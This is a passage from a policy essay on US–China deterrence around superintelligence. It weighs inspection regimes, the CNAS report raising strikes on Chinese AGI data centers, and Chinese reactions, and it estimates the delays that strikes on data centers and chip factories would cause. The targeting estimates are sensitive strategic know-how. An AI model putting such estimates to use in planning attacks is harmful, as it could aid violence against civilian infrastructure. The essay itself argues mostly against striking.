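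Some RAND researchers would rather encourage the hardening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter attacks and protect its progress by making its AI industry resilient. Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, adds mutual promises not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. If hardening lowers *e* from 0.5 to 0.2 in the first row of the table of attacks, the expected loss avoided falls from 15 to 6, and the strike is no longer worthwhile.

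Which approach is safer depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one side could impose its will. Under those conditions resilience is clearly better, because no project would be worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI that builds better AI could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. A rival that believed this would be terrified of a well-hidden, well-protected American project. Mueller notes that a state can't fully pursue both approaches, because it can't make its data centers as safe as possible while also leaving them exposed to reassure rivals.

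MAIM would also do little to reduce the danger that a country loses control of its own AI. Barnett and Scher observe that even if the United States and China could promise not to dominate each other, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Sabotage would prevent this only if governments feared a rival's loss of control as much as they feared its success.

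### What arms control suggests about verification

MAIM's stability depends heavily on inspection, so the history of nuclear verification is relevant. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) criticize AI researchers for often confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian programs to weapons. In the other, rivals check each other's compliance with arms control treaties they have both accepted. MAIM would mostly need the second kind, with Americans and Chinese inspecting each other's most valuable projects.

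Nuclear treaties have been verified in very different ways. Inspectors enforcing the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles had intrusive access to sites, while a global network of sensors monitors for nuclear tests from a distance. Panda concludes that politics has been a greater obstacle than technology. In the 1963 test ban talks, for example, Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

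An AI treaty could easily end up the same way. Governments might agree to declare large training runs, which need visible data centers and a lot of electricity, but not improvements to algorithms or finished models. Such a treaty would still be useful, as the 1963 treaty was, but some routes to a recursion would stay open.

Daley imagines an agreement of this sort between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a certain amount of computation. Operators would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and chips might produce cryptographic proof of the computations they had run without revealing trade secrets. A joint office would compare the records with an inventory of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong.

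The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Daley cites, argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses an enemy can exploit later. For example, an inspector checking what a data center is working on also learns which cables to cut. Daley adds that better AI analysis would let inspectors infer more from the same records, which would improve detection but also expose more secrets. Limiting what inspectors learn leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

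Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that inspecting one would expose the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be recognizably different from civilian AI, for example by using distinct hardware. That could make it easier to spare civilian data centers in a war. It would help MAIM less, since a private company could begin a recursion on civilian hardware for commercial reasons.

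Barnett and Scher look to past disarmament for ways to lengthen breakout times. Countries destroyed existing battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the superpowers dismantled nuclear weapons systems under later treaties. Governments could take apart data centers or chip factories in the same way. They might also have to delete models that can automate research, which a rival would find harder to verify than the scrapping of a ship because someone could secretly keep a copy of the weights.

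The most serious difficulty is that inspection appeals least to the leading state, whose participation matters most. Daley's agreement works only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a leader that expects this gains more from secrecy than from warnings. MAIM assumes that governments do expect this, which is why they would threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would use that threat to make inspection preferable to sabotage for the leader. But a leader that doubts sabotage would work will refuse inspection, and other states will take its refusal as proof that it is hiding something.

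Verification can also take too long to arrange. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. It took effect only in 1990, two years after their scientists visited each other's test sites to measure explosions together. Panda advises AI researchers to develop verification methods now, before there is political demand for them. This is sensible because a government that suspected a rival of starting a recursion would have months at most to persuade that rival to let inspectors in.

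## How much delay an attack on data centers would buy

If a rival refused to admit inspectors, a frightened government could still bomb the rival's data centers. The rival would probably rebuild, so the attack would delay the project without ending it. Rough calculations put the delay from destroying 90% of a country's compute at between six months and almost four years, depending mostly on whether the country can still get new chips.

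### A simple estimate

Suppose a country's usable compute doubles every six months, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. The country has to multiply the surviving tenth by ten, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months. If compute doubles every *T* months and a share *s* survives, the delay is

*T* × log₂(1/*s*).

Destroying half the compute therefore sets the victim back only six months, and destroying 99 percent sets it back 40 months. The attacker would gain as much time from destroying the next 9 percent as from the first 90, but that 9 percent is likely to be spread over many smaller sites.

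The formula assumes that the surviving tenth of the country's compute grows at the same percentage rate as the total did before the attack. The table shows what happens under other assumptions. In every row, the attack destroys 90 percent of the compute.

| What happens next | Months to regain the lost capacity |
|---|---|
| Compute doubles every six months, starting from the surviving tenth | 20 |
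| The same, but better algorithms also halve the computing needed each year | 13 |
| The same as the first row, but one developer's share of the country's chips rises from 25 to 90 percent | 9, for that developer |
| Chip factories deliver everything they had planned to | Just under 6 |
| No new chips arrive for two years, then compute grows as in the first row | 44 |

The fourth row is so low because compute was growing so fast. If a country's compute doubles in six months, the chips it receives in that time add as much capacity as it had at the start. Factories that kept to their schedule would make up the losses within six months. The new chips would still need buildings and electricity, which can take longer to replace, so the true figure is probably between the first row and the fourth.

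The second row may be too optimistic for the victim, because researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and they could run fewer with fewer chips. But they would keep what they had already learned.

These delays apply to future models, since copies of the weights stored elsewhere would preserve the existing ones. Losing every copy is unlikely but would be much worse. Retraining a model that had originally taken three months would take about 13 months on the surviving tenth of the compute, even if that compute doubled every six months.

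### A fuller model

In a more detailed model, strikes on American and Chinese compute delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. The model starts with an estimate of the effective compute (computing capacity adjusted for better algorithms) that a developer would need to build superintelligence. It forecasts when each country will have that much, removes the chips that an attack destroys, and recalculates the date. Losing chips also slows the improvement of algorithms.

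The model relies on data about known data centers, and those data are sparse for China. In the model, China has about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, and its share falls to 9 percent by the time of an attack because the United States closes off some of the ways Chinese companies get chips.

The delay depends more on the choice of targets than on the share of compute destroyed:

| Target | Result in the model |
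|---|---|
| The largest data centers, holding 50 to 90 percent of compute | Little delay, because new chips soon replace the old ones |
| Chip factories and the plants that package advanced chips | Nearly ten times the delay at best, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both | About the same maximum delay, but it holds up better if the attack comes late |
| Both, followed by the destruction of 90 percent of new compute every month | Much longer delays |

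Chip factories are an attractive target because fewer than a dozen plants make or package the most advanced chips, and destroying them would probably eliminate more than 90 percent of new compute for years. But many of those chips come from Taiwan, so an American or Chinese attack on the factories would draw in a third party and damage the attacker's own supply. And by the time there is clear evidence of a dangerous AI project, its owner may already have installed most of the chips it needs.

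The results depend heavily on how the victim responds. In one scenario, its government gives the leading developer 90% of surviving and newly delivered chips, and the developer stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the delay from an attack on both data centers and factories. If the attacker hits only the factories, the leading developer could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the US government into pooling American chips, which would speed up the project China wanted to slow.

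The model assumes that the victim keeps spending as planned, but investors and insurers might well abandon data centers that an enemy has just bombed. That would make the delay longer than the model estimates, unless the government paid instead. But the model could also overestimate the delay, because it assumes that the attack destroys its targets. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites on the territory of a nuclear power, many of them with several halls or power connections, and wrecking a building doesn't necessarily wreck the chips. Yandex said its supercomputers survived the Ukrainian strikes.

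An early attack causes a much longer delay than a late one, but the case for it rests on weaker evidence. In the model, no attack during the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years, because by then AI is speeding up the research. The simple formula gives the same general result. If usable compute doubled every two months instead of six, losing 90 percent of it would cause a delay of less than seven months.

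The model also suggests that while the United States leads, China has more reason to attack but is less able to. China has far less compute and is more likely to fall behind, but it would need to destroy more targets than the United States would, farther from its own bases. It also depends on imported Nvidia chips, which come from the factories it would have to destroy.

A successful attack could reverse those roles. Suppose a country that is six months behind delays its rival by 20 months. The attacker is now 14 months ahead, and the rival has the same motive to attack that the attacker had, as well as a grievance over the first attack.

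### What the CNAS report recommends

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered what the United States should do if China were about to pull ahead. The paper is by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes assumes that AGI is close or has already arrived and examines how it might change the balance of power, but he does not predict that China will get there first.

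According to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, Stokes wants the US government to develop technical indicators of progress toward AGI and set up channels for AI diplomacy with allies and China. He also recommends exercises to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If China succeeds anyway, he wants Washington to be ready to reverse-engineer the technology or obtain it some other way.

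Stokes discusses military strikes as one form of intervention. He wants the government to consider striking the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before it exists, and The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) describes this fairly. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site, quotes his warning that this would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He is less worried about hacking, and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

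Stokes recommends preparing for a decision about strikes, but other accounts present this as a recommendation to strike. Wilkins summarizes Stokes as wanting to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". In the headline of *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Collins (2026) attributes that instruction to Stokes. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) calls the idea a mad proposal and says in its headline that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers.

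The difference is real but may not reassure Beijing. At an online event the week after publication, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Officials would also have to decide which buildings to hit and with which weapons. A government that had done all this would have a plan of attack, whatever its intentions. Beijing could also see the intelligence gathering as preparation for an attack.

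Still, planning could make an attack less likely. Officials who worked through the details might find that they would have to hit dozens of sites to delay the rival by a year or two, and a president who had seen that estimate would be harder to persuade to attack in a crisis.

The report also contains a good argument against bombing. According to 愛傳媒, Stokes writes that the first country to develop AGI would not automatically dominate the world, because it would still have to turn the technology into economic, military and political power. If he is right, the United States would have time to catch up, and a strike would prevent a smaller loss. He also suggests stealing the technology, which would close the gap without destroying anything, but concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to steal technological secrets.

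### Chinese reactions

Chinese reactions came mostly from commentators and the media, and no Chinese official appears to have responded publicly to the report. According to WinFuture, state media equated armed attacks on civilian infrastructure with terrorism and feared that merely discussing them in Washington would harden positions there. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese commentary, acknowledges that a think tank's report isn't government policy, but says technological competition is no reason to declare war. It restates China's position that people must keep control of military AI.

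The Shanghai outlet Kankan News (2026) quoted Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in the city, in an article whose headline attributed the talk of attacks to American anxiety.

The most detailed response came from Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) says that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He says it should first retaliate against American military bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, and also hit targets in the United States, if necessary with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. He wants China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

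Hu says he does not want a war. He thinks Washington might attack if it believed China would not strike back, so he wants to make retaliation look certain and painful, a strategy known as deterrence by punishment.

He is retired and writes as a private citizen, so his article is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. He notes that officials do not discuss such confrontations in public. But he shows how a limited strike could escalate. American warning systems can't identify what kind of warhead an incoming missile carries, so American officials would have minutes to decide whether a conventional reprisal was a nuclear attack. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but that promise would not help much if Washington mistook a conventional missile for a nuclear one.

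Some American reactions were just as hostile. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that such strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centers over how China might use them in the future. Meanwhile, 愛傳媒 reported that the American and Chinese governments were preparing formal talks on AI safety for mid-September.

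### When leaders choose to attack

American advisers' willingness to take such risks depends heavily on what they think AGI would do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes crisis exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to progress toward AGI. Those who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a large advantage were more willing to consider steps that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried most about falling behind China favored countering its progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

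The participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left before AGI. This is worrying because nobody knows how to measure that. Two presidents given the same intelligence could reach opposite decisions because their advisers had different theories about AI.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction that great powers will attack each other's AI projects into separate claims. This is useful because a government could be terrified of a rival's AI and still decide that bombing would make things worse, or it might wait because it thought it could win the race. The risk of an attack is probably greatest when a government understands what is at stake, can see the rival's project and no longer expects to catch up.

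Past decisions about weapons programs and deployments suggest some further conditions.

| Year | Possible attacker and target | Main consideration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | United States, Soviet missiles in Cuba | The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile | Blockade |
| 1964 | United States, China's nuclear plants | Bombing would probably cause only a temporary delay | No attack |
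| 1981 | Israel, Iraq's reactor | There was one exposed target, and Iraq could do little in return | Attack |
| 1994 | United States, North Korea's reactor | A war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea | Negotiation |
| 2007 | Israel, a reactor in Syria | There was one target, and Israel's silence let Syria ignore the attack | Attack |

In these cases, leaders attacked when there was one building to destroy and the owner could do little to retaliate. They held back when some targets might survive or the reprisal could be terrible. Attacking a large Chinese or American AI project would carry both risks, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and Fuhrmann and Kreps's larger study found no such caution, though most of the targets in it had no nuclear weapons.

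The 1964 decision is the closest parallel. A State Department planning paper from that April estimated that bombing would shut down China's nuclear plants for perhaps four or five years at best, which is near the top of the range in the model of strikes on compute. The paper concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify such a risky attack. China tested its first bomb that October, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. The United States had accepted that a hostile government would have a dangerous technology, and the result was much better than a war would have been.

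Supporters of a strike can reply that a country with superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone else, which would make 1964 a poor guide. But they would have to be very sure of this before relying on it, and Stokes himself doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance.

RAND argues in another paper on AGI that both governments will want to avoid a war caused by miscalculation, and that neither can manage every danger alone. For example, terrorists might use AGI to develop new weapons, or an autonomous system might set off a crisis. Bombing the other government's data centers would make it much harder to work together on either problem. Frelinger and Mueller propose making American AI more resilient and preparing defenses against whatever weapons a rival's AI produces. The United States could then survive losing the race, so it would have less reason to start a war to avoid losing.

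### What would have to happen next

A delay is worth risking war only if the rival's project becomes less dangerous during it. Otherwise the attacker will face the same decision again in a year or two, against an angrier and better-defended opponent.

Suppose a government thinks that a rival's project has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster, and that a war would be equally bad. Without a strike, there is a 15 percent chance that the two countries will reach an agreement that removes the danger. If the time gained by a strike raised that chance to 25 percent, the risk of disaster would fall by 3 percentage points, from 25.5 to 22.5 percent. The strike would be worthwhile only if it carried less than a 3 percent risk of war. If the strike made an agreement less likely, it would not be worth any risk of war on these grounds.

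These numbers are invented, but 3 percent is a demanding limit for an attack on dozens of targets inside a nuclear power. They also leave out the value of the delay itself, which has some value if it postpones a disaster and might give the attacker time for other things.

Bombing might lead to an agreement on inspections if it convinces the victim that it can't finish its project safely. But Iran responded to bombing by shutting inspectors out, and its 2015 nuclear agreement took three years to negotiate. An American or Chinese negotiator would have about 20 months to reach a deal, while the victim was deciding whether to retaliate.

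Researchers could use the delay to learn how to control very capable AI systems, which would help most if both countries did this. But the attacked country would probably move its work into protected military sites and concentrate on abilities that could prevent another attack. Its researchers might then have less time for safety than they would have had without the attack.

The attacker could use the delay to try to build superintelligence first. This would work only if its own data centers survived the reprisal. If each side destroyed 90 percent of the other's compute, both would lose about 20 months and the race would resume with roughly the same gap. Having just bombed a competitor, the attacker would also have to convince everyone else that it wouldn't abuse its victory.

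The attacker could avoid relying on any of these by bombing new data centers as they opened. In the model, only this kind of attack keeps compute low for long, but it would mean bombing the rival every month, and the two countries would then be at war.

Negotiating an agreement is the most promising use of the time gained by an attack, but a government could negotiate without attacking first. It could propose a pause in the largest training runs, which would give both sides more time. The rival might refuse or cheat, so this could easily fail. But the government could then try something else, without having launched a strike it couldn't take back.
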